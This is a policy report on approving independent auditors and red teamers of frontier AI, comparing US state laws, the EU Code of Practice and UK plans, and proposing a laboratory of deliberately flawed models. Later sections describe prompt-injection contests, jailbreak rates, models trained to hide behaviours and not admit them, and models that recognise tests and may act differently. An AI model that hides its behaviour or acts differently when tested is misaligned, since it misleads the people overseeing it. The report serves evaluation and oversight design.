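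Other parts of capability testing need different expertise. A penetration tester cannot judge whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work. Measuring how much a model helps a novice takes a controlled experiment in which one group uses the model and another works without it. Testers also have to try hard to bring out the model's best performance. If they give it poor tools or stop it after an hour, they may wrongly report that it lacks a capability it could have shown with better tools and a full day.

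The published descriptions of CREST's August scheme and the four exams in the table do not cover these skills. The scheme and exams are aimed at companies that build products on AI models, where most of the demand for AI testing is likely to be. An OSAI certificate or CREST's August accreditation could therefore support a tester's claim to be able to attack the housing association's assistant, and would be some evidence of the ability to test a model's safeguards. It would be almost no evidence that the holder is qualified to tell a government that a new model is unable to help with a biological weapon.

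## Who decides which outsiders may evaluate or audit frontier AI?

The companies that build frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) mostly choose the outsiders who examine it. From 2028, Illinois will require the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year, and the EU's code of practice already commits its signatories to using outside evaluators. Neither Illinois nor the code names a body to approve these outsiders. California will approve some evaluators itself, but no developer has to hire one.

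### Illinois's annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires some AI companies to hire a third party each year to check that they comply with the Act's main safety section. A company must do this if it trains a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and, together with its affiliates, took in over $500 million in the previous year. The requirement starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the company first qualifies, if that is later.

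The Act requires the auditor to have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", including experience employing or contracting with people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. It doesn't mention an exam, a certificate or a minimum number of past audits. An accounting firm that has twice brought in a former AI researcher as a contractor could argue that it qualifies, and at first it would have to convince only the developer that wants to hire it.

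The independence rules are clearer. Neither side may have "a financial interest in the other party", so an auditor cannot own shares in its client, and the developer may not make the fee depend on the result. But the developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the next year, much as a merchant can switch between payment card scanning vendors. The PCI Council can remove a lenient vendor from its list, but Illinois has no equivalent list.

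Developers must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what they publish. They may require the auditor to read everything on their premises, and may restrict notes and copies. The Act doesn't mention letting the auditor use the model, perhaps because the audit mainly checks whether the company keeps its own promises. For example, a developer might promise in its published safety framework to test whether each new model could help someone make a biological weapon. The auditor would look for records showing that the company ran the test and acted on the result. Even a careful auditor could miss that the test was too easy.

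The auditor's report must explain the methods, name the people involved, disclose any conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. State officials can ask for the report, but the developer may redact trade secrets and security details from their copy, so officials may struggle to judge the auditor's work. A developer that skips the audit risks a penalty of up to $1 million, or $3 million for a later violation, but the Act sets no penalty for an auditor who does the job badly.

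Auditors must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Financial auditors have detailed standards of that name, but AI safety has no agreed equivalent. In *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) object that the Act describes a profession that does not exist. According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, the delay until 2028 gave the field about a year and a half to build the expertise. By December 2026, about thirteen months of that remained.

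### The EU's external evaluators

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks for more technical expertise. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, in addition to their own tests. The Code is voluntary, and its safety chapter concerns only the few providers whose models fall under the AI Act's systemic-risk rules, according to the European Commission.

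These evaluators need "significant domain expertise" in the risk they are testing for, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and experience of evaluating models. They must also keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. For evaluation teams in general, the Code suggests credentials rather than tests of skill: a PhD or recognised publications relevant to the risk, having designed a respected evaluation method, three years' relevant work, or equivalent experience.

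The Code is much more specific than the Illinois Act about access. Where appropriate, evaluators should be able to examine the model's internal calculations and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. They should also get the version with the fewest safeguards, because testers can learn little about a model's knowledge of viruses if it refuses every question about them. The Code describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Developers may not store or analyse the evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission, which should make it harder to prepare a model for the next round of tests.

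The Code also defines independence more broadly, requiring that an evaluator have "no financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A small evaluation company that earns 80% of its income from one developer but owns no shares in that developer would probably satisfy the Illinois rule on financial interests. It would have trouble meeting the EU definition, because losing that client could ruin it.

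The signatory decides whether an evaluator meets these requirements. The EU's AI Office can ask for a detailed description of the evaluations, but the Code does not provide for a list of approved evaluators.

Signatories may also do without external evaluators if the model is similar to, or safer than, one whose risks are already known to be acceptable. The same applies if they searched early and failed to appoint anyone qualified, for instance after a public call lasting 20 business days. In that second case, they must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the model's risks are acceptable. The second exemption is realistic because there are few qualified evaluators. But a developer could offer a contract so restrictive that no good evaluator would sign it, then report that its search had failed.

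### New York, California and the proposals in Congress

New York and California also regulate frontier developers, but neither state requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Advocates had pushed for an audit requirement in both states, but MultiState reports that neither final law included it. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* explains that developers in both states must describe how they use third parties. Neither law sets qualifications for those third parties.

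On 9 September 2026, California's governor signed two further laws on the evaluators themselves. The first, whose text is in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations" (IVOs). An applicant must submit its qualifications and its proposed benchmarks and methods. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of AI, has people with "sufficient technical expertise" and remains free from the control of the companies it assesses. Those companies may pay an IVO at "reasonable market rates", provided the fee doesn't depend on the result.

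The agency will examine processes and people's credentials, mostly on paper, much as CREST does when it accredits testing companies. SB 813 doesn't require a practical test or a review of finished audits, though the agency could add either when it writes the criteria. It must also write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, taking account of problems such as misrepresentations in audit reports and lapses in cybersecurity. Each IVO must report every year on its methods and any relevant changes to its funding.

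SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an independent verification organization (IVO), or give IVOs the right to examine anyone's model. Some developers may hire one in case of a lawsuit, because an audit that follows a standard identified by the state is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a case over harm caused by an AI system. This doesn't necessarily give them a reason to want a strict audit.

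The second law, AB 1405, creates a register of AI auditors, who must register by 2029, according to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026). CIO Dive reports that the register comes with standards for independence, transparency and integrity. A registered auditor is not necessarily a designated IVO. The agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025).

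Kalkar and colleagues also list other American laws and bills under which a public body would approve evaluators. The table shows the status of each law and bill in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Stage | Who would approve evaluators | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection, for a pilot with up to five IVOs | Voluntary |
| Ohio HB 628 | Introduced in December 2025 | State attorney general | Voluntary |
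| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress, June 2026 | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body | Twice a year, for frontier models |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced in Congress, July 2026 | Department of Commerce | Compulsory twice a year, for very large frontier developers |

Either of the federal proposals would fill the gap in the Illinois Act by pairing regular audits with licensed auditors. A developer could choose to follow the federal law instead of the Illinois Act if the state judged the federal audit and reporting rules to be at least equivalent to its own.

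### Access on the developer's terms

Approval is of little use to evaluators who can't access the model. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), developers decide who receives access and in what form, and researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats. Clients have similar power over a penetration test, but a council that leaves out its weakest server mainly misleads itself. A developer's restrictions on an evaluation may mislead regulators and the public.

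Kalkar and colleagues report that in September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to place independent evaluators inside their companies with "employee-like" privileges. Anthropic then worked with the consulting firm Accenture to set up an evaluation practice. These evaluators may see far more than outsiders normally do, but Kalkar and colleagues argue that tensions over publishing the findings already threaten their independence. An evaluator with full access who isn't allowed to publish can help the developer fix problems but can't reassure anyone else.

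*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that the contract between developer and evaluator settle access rights, the handling of information, conflicts of interest and legal protection for the evaluator. A developer might reasonably insist that evaluators use its computers and let it log their activity, since a stolen model could do real harm. But if the developer also controls the evaluators' notes and records too tightly, the assessment becomes less independent or less credible. Rotating evaluators would help keep them from growing too familiar with the company, though each new evaluator would need time to learn how its systems work.

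The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include leading developers, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a company's expertise. Its member firms use these assessments "where appropriate", and each developer decides when that is unless the laws described above apply.

### Standards and guidance for evaluators

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have a more formal system, but it covers a different kind of audit. An AI company can hire a certification body to check its management system against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for these certification bodies. National accreditation bodies such as UKAS decide which of them are competent. In 2025, UKAS's second group of applicants had 12 organisations.

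The accreditation body examines the certification body's processes and the competence of its auditors. It generally also watches auditors at work, which CREST does not seem to do. These auditors check how the AI company assigns responsibility, records risks and reviews its decisions, but they do not have to show that they can make a model misbehave. An AI company could therefore hold a valid certificate even if its assistant obeyed every instruction hidden in an email. ISO 9001 certificates have the same limitation.

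Governments have written guidance on testing the models themselves. The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU, the UK, the US and Singapore. It describes how to carry out a sound evaluation but does not provide a way to approve evaluators.

The UK AI Security Institute summarises a Canadian proposal that evaluators explain their purpose and methods openly but withhold details that could help somebody build a weapon or get around a model's safeguards. Publishing test questions could also spoil them, because they might end up in later models' training data. The owner of any future approval scheme would therefore need to see more than the published report to judge an evaluator's work.

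Singapore has concentrated on practical testing. In February 2025, its AI Verify Foundation launched a pilot that paired testing companies with organisations using generative AI, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The companies tested real applications to help turn emerging testing practices into common norms. Those norms could eventually inform an accreditation standard, but taking part in the pilot does not show that a company tests well. The applications also differ from the frontier models that Illinois and the EU are concerned with.

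Partnership on AI recommends that professional associations do more of the checking by vetting applicants, publishing lists of members, investigating complaints and removing members who break the rules. It also suggests that membership agreements could let associations see information about members' clients. That would allow them to read delivered work, as the NCSC does under CHECK.

None of these standards or programmes seems to test evaluators' skill directly, by giving them a model with known faults and counting how many they find.

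### The UK's plan to start with people

The UK government considered three ways to improve AI assurance, its term for checking whether AI systems are trustworthy. It could certify or register individual professionals, certify the processes they use, or accredit companies. In September 2025, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology chose to start with individuals. The plan covers the whole assurance market, from checks on recruitment software to audits of the most advanced systems, so it was not designed mainly for frontier models.

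The department argued against certifying processes on the grounds that the standards for testing AI were too new. Assurance companies also combine several processes to suit each client, so a certificate for one process, such as bias testing, might cover only a small part of a job. A certificate could make it seem that experts agreed on a method when they did not, and could discourage companies from improving it. The department also pointed to the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying security products, where approval took six months to a year on average. Such delays are a bigger problem for frontier models than for most products, because a testing method could be out of date within a year of being certified.

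It would be hard to write one set of requirements for accrediting companies because their services vary so much, and there were few standards to accredit them against. The department thought certifying companies' management systems might be the most practical option in the near term. That would give buyers some evidence about a company's processes but almost none about its testing.

The argument for starting with people is that a company could show buyers that its staff had suitable skills, whatever mix of services it sold. Good courses and qualifications would also bring more people into the field. But the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology thought it might be premature to set up a regulated professional body. It first wanted a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills, followed by professional certification or registration, perhaps beginning with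 auditors. It conceded that the quality of existing certificates was hard to judge and that no UKAS-accredited organisation issued any of them.

The department cited the UK Cyber Security Council, which sets the standard for penetration testers' professional titles, as an example of a successful approach. But those titles build on technical exams that CREST and the Cyber Scheme had already developed, and AI auditors would start with much less. Even with those exams, the Cyber Scheme's assessors struggled to agree on grades in their trial. Assessors of AI auditors would probably find it harder, because the necessary skills are still unclear.

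A consortium is now working on the plan. BCS, the professional body for IT, chairs the consortium with the department's support, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). BCS's *Government launches roadmap to trusted third party AI assurance* describes the code of ethics and skills framework as steps toward professional certification. BCS had already called for a register of AI assurance professionals, so it is not neutral on whether the country needs one.

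### Approving auditors now or later

Opponents of early approval argue that nobody can yet say what makes a good AI auditor. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce told a hearing on AB 1405 that the proposed register was "premature" because the field lacked objective standards for judging auditors. She predicted that without clear standards, the register would lead to inconsistent audits and "breed distrust". Businesses that might have to pay for audits have an obvious reason to say this, but the UK government, which had no such reason, reached a similar view about regulating the profession.

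Penetration testing somewhat supports this argument, since buyers can easily read too much into CREST's approval. The public might give even more weight to a state's approval of an AI auditor, but would learn little from it if the state had read only the auditor's policies and CVs.

Supporters reply that developers will hire outsiders anyway, and that without an approval body, developers alone will decide who is competent. Brundage (2026) points out that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains, and argues that this is becoming untenable. At the same Californian hearing, Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition compared AI audits to audited financial statements, without which, he said, "businesses would not work". The comparison shows why independent audits are worth having, but it doesn't answer Bennett's objection, because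 financial auditors can check accounts against detailed accounting rules and AI auditors have nothing comparable.

Kalkar and colleagues make a more worrying comparison, to the agencies that rated mortgage-backed securities before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks chose and paid the agencies, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one could try another. Kalkar and colleagues fear that AI developers will shop around for evaluators in the same way. But, as they mention, the government had designated the rating agencies, so official approval did not prevent the problem and may even have made investors more trusting.

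One proposal would take the choice of evaluator away from developers. Developers would pay compulsory fees into a fund, and its administrator would select, assign and pay the evaluators. A separate body would decide which evaluators qualified. An evaluator would then have no reason to please the developer in the hope of being hired again. Such a fund would need legislation, and its administrator would still need some way of telling good evaluators from bad ones.

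To deal with the lack of standards, Kalkar and colleagues propose granting approval in stages. At first, the approval body would check only what it can check today, such as an evaluator's technical expertise, knowledge of the subject and quality controls. As researchers establish which testing methods work, the body would require evaluators to use them for approval. Each approval would cover a particular kind of work, so an evaluator approved to assess AI tutors could not automatically assess a model's hacking abilities. The body would also review a random sample of evaluations, along with the most consequential ones and any that drew credible complaints.

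This answers part of Bennett's objection, because a scheme can openly begin with modest requirements. But the first stage would still rest on credentials and documents, and poor evaluators may be hard to remove later. CREST doesn't seem to have publicly expelled a member for bad testing. The pool of qualified people is also small and overlaps heavily with the developers' own staff, as Kalkar and colleagues acknowledge. A new approval body would probably have to recruit from the same group, and might approve people who think about risk as its own members do.

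Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since they belong to organisations that promote independent evaluation. But they acknowledge that there are currently neither criteria nor institutions for certifying AI evaluators, which is close to what the sceptics say. The two sides differ mainly over whether a public body should start granting and withdrawing approval before the standards are ready.

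For most AI products, the British approach of waiting seems reasonable, because a bad early standard could be hard to undo and buyers can question testers themselves in the meantime. Waiting is harder to defend for the Illinois audits, which will start in 2028 whether or not anyone has worked out who is competent to do them. Illinois could at least keep a public list of the auditors that developers hire and give its officials the right to read unredacted reports. Neither step would require an agreed standard, and officials could begin to see which auditors had looked closely and which had mostly accepted the developer's account.

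## Which features of these schemes would work for AI red teaming?

Process audits and reviews of delivered reports could be adapted to AI red teaming with moderate changes. Practical exams and laboratory tests would need more work, because an attack on a model may succeed only sometimes and may stop working within months. The laboratory test is still the feature most worth adapting, because planting known flaws is the clearest way to see what a tester misses.

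### Process audits

AI red teamers and penetration testers both attack a system with its owner's permission. Both need a contract that sets out what they may touch, insurance in case they break something, and a safe place to keep their findings. Attacks on a model have uncertain results, but so do some established cybersecurity tests. Cybersecurity red teams also test people, for instance with phishing emails, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), and the same email fools some employees and not others.

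The main difference for an auditor is that AI red teamers have no settled list of flaws to look for. A network scanner has a library of known weaknesses, and a CHECK tester must cover at least OWASP's ten web risks. If the housing association asks two companies to red-team its repairs assistant, one might look for abusive replies and the other for leaked tenancy details, so both could do careful work and have no findings in common.

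The wording of testers' instructions also affects what they find. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) rewrote instructions from five real exercises into 45 versions and gave each version to the same AI attacker, which made 22,500 attacks in total on five models. Changing the kind of harm named in the instructions typically shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for changing the model. Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included worked examples and 14.4% when they did not. The examples appeared alongside other features of the original instructions, so they may not have caused the whole difference. Human testers might also respond less strongly than an AI does.

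An auditor should read the instructions that a testing company gives its testers, whether human or AI, and check that its reports disclose them. As Feffer and colleagues point out, an exercise cannot guarantee the absence of harms that nobody told the testers to look for. A company that wanted to please a client could write narrow instructions, follow them and find very little.

The auditor would also have to check a wider range of expertise. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) lists cloud security, machine learning, data governance and knowledge of the client's own field among the skills a test may require. Tests for dangerous capabilities need experts from outside computer security. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes scoring AI-written instructions for biology experiments on a ten-point scale, then trying some of them in a real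 laboratory to check whether the scores were meaningful. An auditor with a background in network security could not judge that work, but could check that a named biologist designed and marked it. The scheme owner could then limit each company's approval to the fields in which it has such experts.

### Practical exams

Public hacking contests already show how to run a practical exam in attacking AI, and an examiner could copy most of the format of the one described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Participants attacked AI agents without knowing which company's model they faced. The organisers introduced new targets each week and used software to judge the attacks, and human experts heard appeals.

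If one success were enough, as in the older exams, an examiner could give marks for attacks that don't work reliably. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through text hidden in emails, files and web pages. The success rate ranged from 0.5% on the most resistant model to 8.5% on the least resistant. When the organisers reran a selection of successful attacks on the same models, many failed.

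A candidate could therefore pass with a lucky attack or fail with a good one. Examiners could largely solve this by running each attack repeatedly. Suppose they run each one 20 times and require at least five successes. An attack that works half the time would fall short only 0.6% of the time, and one that works 5% of the time would pass only 0.3% of the time. If the examiners ran each attack once, the good attack would fail half the time.

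A harder problem is that attacks tend to work less well on newer models. The organisers' collection of successful attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro but only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If an exam uses current models, a candidate who sits it in September may face a much harder test than one who sat it in March. Using the same fixed model for years would be fairer, but candidates would share attacks that work on it, and the certificate would increasingly reflect skill against an obsolete product.

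The choice of model also affects what a pass shows about a candidate's skill. The 44 selected attacks that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus. An exam with only weak targets would pass people who have little chance against a well-defended product, so at least one target should be hard to attack.

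Even a good exam would identify only people who meet a minimum standard, which may be less useful in AI red teaming than in network testing. Dziemian and colleagues found that a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the results. They also identified five families of attack that worked on several models with only small changes, and four of the five each came from a single person. Clients would gain most from hiring people like that, but an exam would not distinguish them from everyone else who passed. A biologist who tests models for dangerous knowledge would need an entirely different exam.

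### A laboratory of flawed models

The PCI Council tests scanning vendors on a network whose weaknesses the examiners know. The AI equivalent would be a set of models with planted flaws. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is one such set, built for research. It consists of 56 versions of an open model, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and not to admit it. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about its behaviour.

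The investigator identified the behaviour 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone, and 58.0% of the time with the best additional tool, which used a second model to generate many varied prompts. A scheme owner needs to distinguish better methods from worse ones, and can use this kind of laboratory to do so.

But the ranking depends on which flaws the laboratory plants. Using chat alone, the investigator found a behaviour labelled "Animal Welfare" in 60 of 64 runs and one labelled "Defer To Users" in only 17. When it also had summaries of conversations from another auditing program, it found "Defer To Users" in 41 runs but "Animal Welfare" in only 37. Two vendors could therefore swap places if the laboratory planted one of these flaws instead of the other. There is no settled list of the flaws that real models have, so nobody can say which mix is right.

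Sheshadri and colleagues counted a run as successful if any of the investigator's ten guesses was correct, so the investigator was not penalised for nine wrong ones. A client would have to look into all ten. A laboratory for testing vendors should therefore include some sound models and penalise false alarms.

Testing vendors once a year would probably be too infrequent. The UK AI Security Institute compared two leading systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to break the first, using a publicly known attack. Breaking the second took over seven hours and required a new attack. A vendor that passed in January using known attacks might find almost no vulnerabilities in new systems by July.

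### Rare failures and the pass mark

Suppose the laboratory plants one flaw in a model and passes any vendor that finds it. If each attempt independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of revealing the flaw, a vendor that makes 500 attempts has a 0.999⁵⁰⁰ chance of missing it, or about 61%. For a 95% chance of finding it, the vendor needs ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 attempts, or about 2,995. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure and notes that the largest of eight widely used test sets has only 2,100 prompts.

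A pass mark based on this flaw would mostly measure luck and patience. If ten equally good vendors made 500 attempts each, about four would pass. If the other six tried again the next day, about two more would pass without having improved. A vendor with no skill but plenty of computing power could send the same prompt 3,000 times and would almost certainly pass.

Planting more flaws makes the test much better at distinguishing thorough vendors from less thorough ones. Suppose the laboratory plants 20 flaws of this kind, tells vendors what sort of behaviour to look for, and sets the pass mark at 13. A vendor that makes 500 attempts at each flaw would find about eight on average and pass only 2% of the time. One that makes 2,000 attempts at each would find about 17 and fail only 0.3% of the time. With a single planted flaw, the first vendor would pass 39% of the time and the second would fail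 14% of the time. However, the second vendor has to make 40,000 attempts to test for all 20 flaws, which is realistic only with automation.

Real attempts are rarely independent, because testers reuse wordings. Kaur gives a rough correction for this. If a vendor's 500 prompts are 20 templates with 25 variations each, and the results within each template are slightly correlated (a correlation of 0.1), the prompts carry about as much information as 147 independent ones. The chance of missing the one-in-1,000 flaw then rises from 61% to about 86%. A report that gives only the number of prompts can therefore make a test look more thorough than it was.

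Small tests are still useful for finding common failures. If a flaw appears once in 100 attempts on average, a tester who makes 299 independent attempts has a 95% chance of finding it. If 500 independent attempts produce no failure, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate against those attacks is below about 0.6%. For a chatbot that receives a million similar requests a month, that rate could still mean up to 6,000 failures a month.

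### Skilled attackers change the rate

A model's failure rate depends on the attack. Suppose a tester tries to make the housing association's assistant reveal a door code, and her attack works once in 1,000 attempts. She then notices that the assistant trusts anything laid out like a message from its scheduling software. She rewrites the attack in that format, and it works once in 50 attempts. The assistant hasn't changed, but she now needs 149 attempts for a 95% chance of at least one success, down from 2,995.

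Differences in skill between testers can be large. The research non-profit FAR.AI used an automated toolkit to look for universal jailbreaks, which it defines as attacks that work on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a field. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), expertise multiplied the number of such jailbreaks about tenfold on some models. A laboratory that calls a flaw "one in 1,000" therefore has to say who was attacking. It could have several experienced testers attack each model first and use their results to set the difficulty.

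A skilled tester also learns from each failed attempt, so her attempts depend on one another and the simple formula no longer applies. Kaur argues that the whole campaign should count as one trial, however many prompts it contains, but that one trial can still be strong evidence. In Kaur's invented example, a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If such a campaign fails to break a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed list of prompts testing for a one-in-1,000 failure would need about 4,400 clean results to provide as much evidence. But a vendor can check whether its campaigns break 90% of unsafe models only by attacking models known to be unsafe. A laboratory would supply these models, which would make its results useful to vendors as well as buyers.

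Near misses can also help testers forecast rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each prompt was to produce dangerous information, even if the model usually refused. From the riskiest of 900 prompts they forecast how risky the worst of 90,000 would be, and 86% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The most efficient version of the method requires the probabilities that the model assigns to each word, which a tester with only a chat window may not have.

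### Models that suspect a test

Unlike a server, a model may behave differently when somebody is testing it, which would mislead the tester. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that recognises a test might behave better than usual, or worse because it realises that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognized evaluations 80% of the time but said so in only 2.3% of interactions. Testers therefore could not reliably tell from the model's replies whether it suspected a test. It is less clear how often suspicion changes what models do. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of its own tests and found only a few cases in which models noticed the test and acted differently, though the search relied partly on what the models wrote down.

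Making a test look real is therefore part of a red teamer's job, and a laboratory could examine this skill by planting a behaviour that a model shows only in conversations that look like ordinary use. A vendor whose tests were obviously artificial would miss the behaviour. Making tests realistic is probably less of a problem for the housing association, because a tester can send realistic emails to a working copy of its assistant, whereas staging a convincing attempt to build a biological weapon is much harder.

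### Reviewing delivered reports

A reviewer of AI red-teaming reports would have the same difficulty the NCSC has with CHECK reports, since neither kind of report lists what the tester missed. But an AI developer can often keep an exact copy of the model and software that the vendor tested, whereas a network changes constantly. The scheme owner could give that copy to a second vendor months later and compare the findings. This would not work if the product relied on another company's model and that company had since withdrawn it.

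Reviewers could also rerun the attacks in a report, if they allowed for chance. If a vendor claims that an attack works 40% of the time and it fails on all 20 reruns, the vendor should explain the discrepancy, because if the claim were true, this would happen only about once in 27,000 cases. If the vendor had claimed a 5% success rate, 20 failures would be unremarkable, because they would happen 36% of the time.

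Success rates in different reports are often not comparable. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) re-examined a study in which a new attack method scored 89% and an older one 31%. The new method had 392 tries at each harmful request, while the older one had one. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try has about a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries. The new method might still be better, but those two scores are not enough to tell.

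The person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded can also distort the rate. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true failure rate of 50%. An automated judge that is 80% accurate on each could report rates of 46% and 60%, because it makes different kinds of mistake on them. A reviewer should therefore check a sample of the verdicts by hand.

Much of this would be easy to require. Kaur, who works for a security vendor's research lab, proposes a reporting template that includes the kind of attack, what the tester counted as one trial, the number of trials and failures, and how well the method detects a known flaw. AI developers rarely publish even the basic figures. In nine of their public documents, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and attempts.

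The reviewer should also ask whether each strange answer matters. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* suggests treating a red-team result as a penetration-test finding only if the tester shows how an attacker could cause it and how it would stop the system from doing its job safely. For example, a door code leaked by the repairs assistant would qualify, but a rude poem would not.

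Dangerous details in the reports are a bigger obstacle. A penetration-test report usually endangers one client, but a report on a model might contain a jailbreak that works on products used by millions of people, or a usable recipe for a poison. Researchers already restrict such material. Dziemian and colleagues published 95 attacks on a weaker model but shared the full set only with British and American government institutes. Feffer and colleagues withheld their attacks from the public after one produced instructions for making ricin.

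A scheme owner that collected full reports would be an attractive target for thieves because the reports would contain working attacks. It could leave the most sensitive reports with the vendor or client, much as CHECK leaves reports on highly classified systems with the client, and send cleared reviewers to read them there. A biologist would also need to review any report on biological risks, and few people have both the expertise and the clearance.

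### One possible scheme

A first scheme could cover only security tests of products built on language models, such as the housing association's assistant. It would leave out tests for dangerous capabilities, which need different specialists and much tighter secrecy. The figures in the table are guesses to show the scale of the work.

| Check | What it examines | How often | Who does it | Burden on the vendor |
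|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company audit | Instructions to testers, records of attempts, staff expertise, storage of attacks | On joining, then every two years | Scheme owner's staff | 5 working days |
| Laboratory test | 30 AI assistants: 20 with planted flaws of varying rarity, 10 sound | Every six months, with new flaws | Independent laboratory | Two testers for a week |
| Report review | Four reports chosen at random, with logs of every attempt | Every year | Cleared reviewers | 1 day per report |
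| Undercover job | A normal-looking order to test a flawed assistant | Every two years | Scheme owner, posing as a client | None beyond the paid work |

A vendor would spend about 27 working days a year on the scheme, mostly on the laboratory test. The scheme would require the lead tester on each job to hold an existing practical certificate, rather than setting its own exam. This would save money and avoid the need to keep another set of exam questions secret.

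The laboratory would record how many flaws each vendor found, how rare they were, and how many false alarms it raised. The scheme owner would publish these results in broad bands instead of a single pass or fail, so that buyers could tell a vendor that found 18 flaws from one that found 11. It would also publish the limits on time and computing power, because a vendor could otherwise raise its score by making more attempts.

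### How a vendor could game it

The easiest way for a vendor to cheat would be to send its two best testers to the laboratory and cheaper ones to ordinary clients. The undercover jobs are meant to catch this, but one job every two years is a small sample, and even a hard-working vendor might miss rare flaws through bad luck. The scheme owner should treat a poor result as a reason to look at more of the vendor's work, not as proof of cheating. Vendors might also recognise the undercover client, especially if it has no trading history and its assistant has a suspicious number of flaws.

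A cleverer vendor could learn to detect how the laboratory plants its flaws. In *AuditBench*, the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on models trained on documents describing their behaviour, but helped much less with models trained on example conversations. If the laboratory always used documents, a vendor could build a tool for that method and score well without getting better at finding real flaws. The laboratory would have to keep changing its methods and could not reuse the AuditBench models, which anyone can download and study.

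Vendors could manipulate reports in subtler ways. A vendor could count 500 variations of one prompt as 500 separate attempts, or persuade the client to accept test instructions that avoid the riskiest parts of the product. Complete logs would expose the inflated count, but manipulation of the instructions is harder to prove because clients have legitimate reasons to limit a test.

The scheme owner's staff are another weak point. The people best qualified to plant flaws and review reports mostly work for vendors or AI developers, or may want to later. Someone who helped build the spring laboratory test could join a vendor before the autumn one. A waiting period would help, but would also deter some of the few people who can do the work.

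### The case for waiting

Nobody yet knows whether success at finding planted flaws predicts success at finding real ones, but the scheme would reward vendors for finding planted flaws from its first day. Testers might concentrate on attacks that the laboratory can score easily, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a code, and neglect problems that nobody has thought to plant. AI red teaming has no settled list of flaws, so the ones in an official test could become the standard list by default. Clients would then pay for tests aimed at outdated attacks, and a government or industry body would appear to vouch for those tests.

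Experience with other schemes supports this worry. PUBLIC's *Ofcom Tech Accreditation Landscape* (2023), a review of 11 schemes for the UK's communications regulator, found that mature approaches are not always suited to new technology. In the AI sector, long reviews had delayed schemes, which soon went back into review because the market had changed. A committee that took two years to agree on a laboratory test for AI red teamers might likewise approve a test that no longer matched the work they do.

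The cost is also hard to justify while there are so few vendors. PUBLIC found that technical testing makes accreditation slower and more expensive because it needs test data, equipment, engineers and qualified assessors. If a laboratory cost $600,000 a year to run, forty vendors sharing the cost equally would pay $15,000 each, but the four companies that CREST had accredited to test AI systems by November 2026 would pay $150,000 each. Small specialist firms, including some of the best testers, might leave the market. The experts who built the laboratory would also have less time to find flaws in products that people already use.

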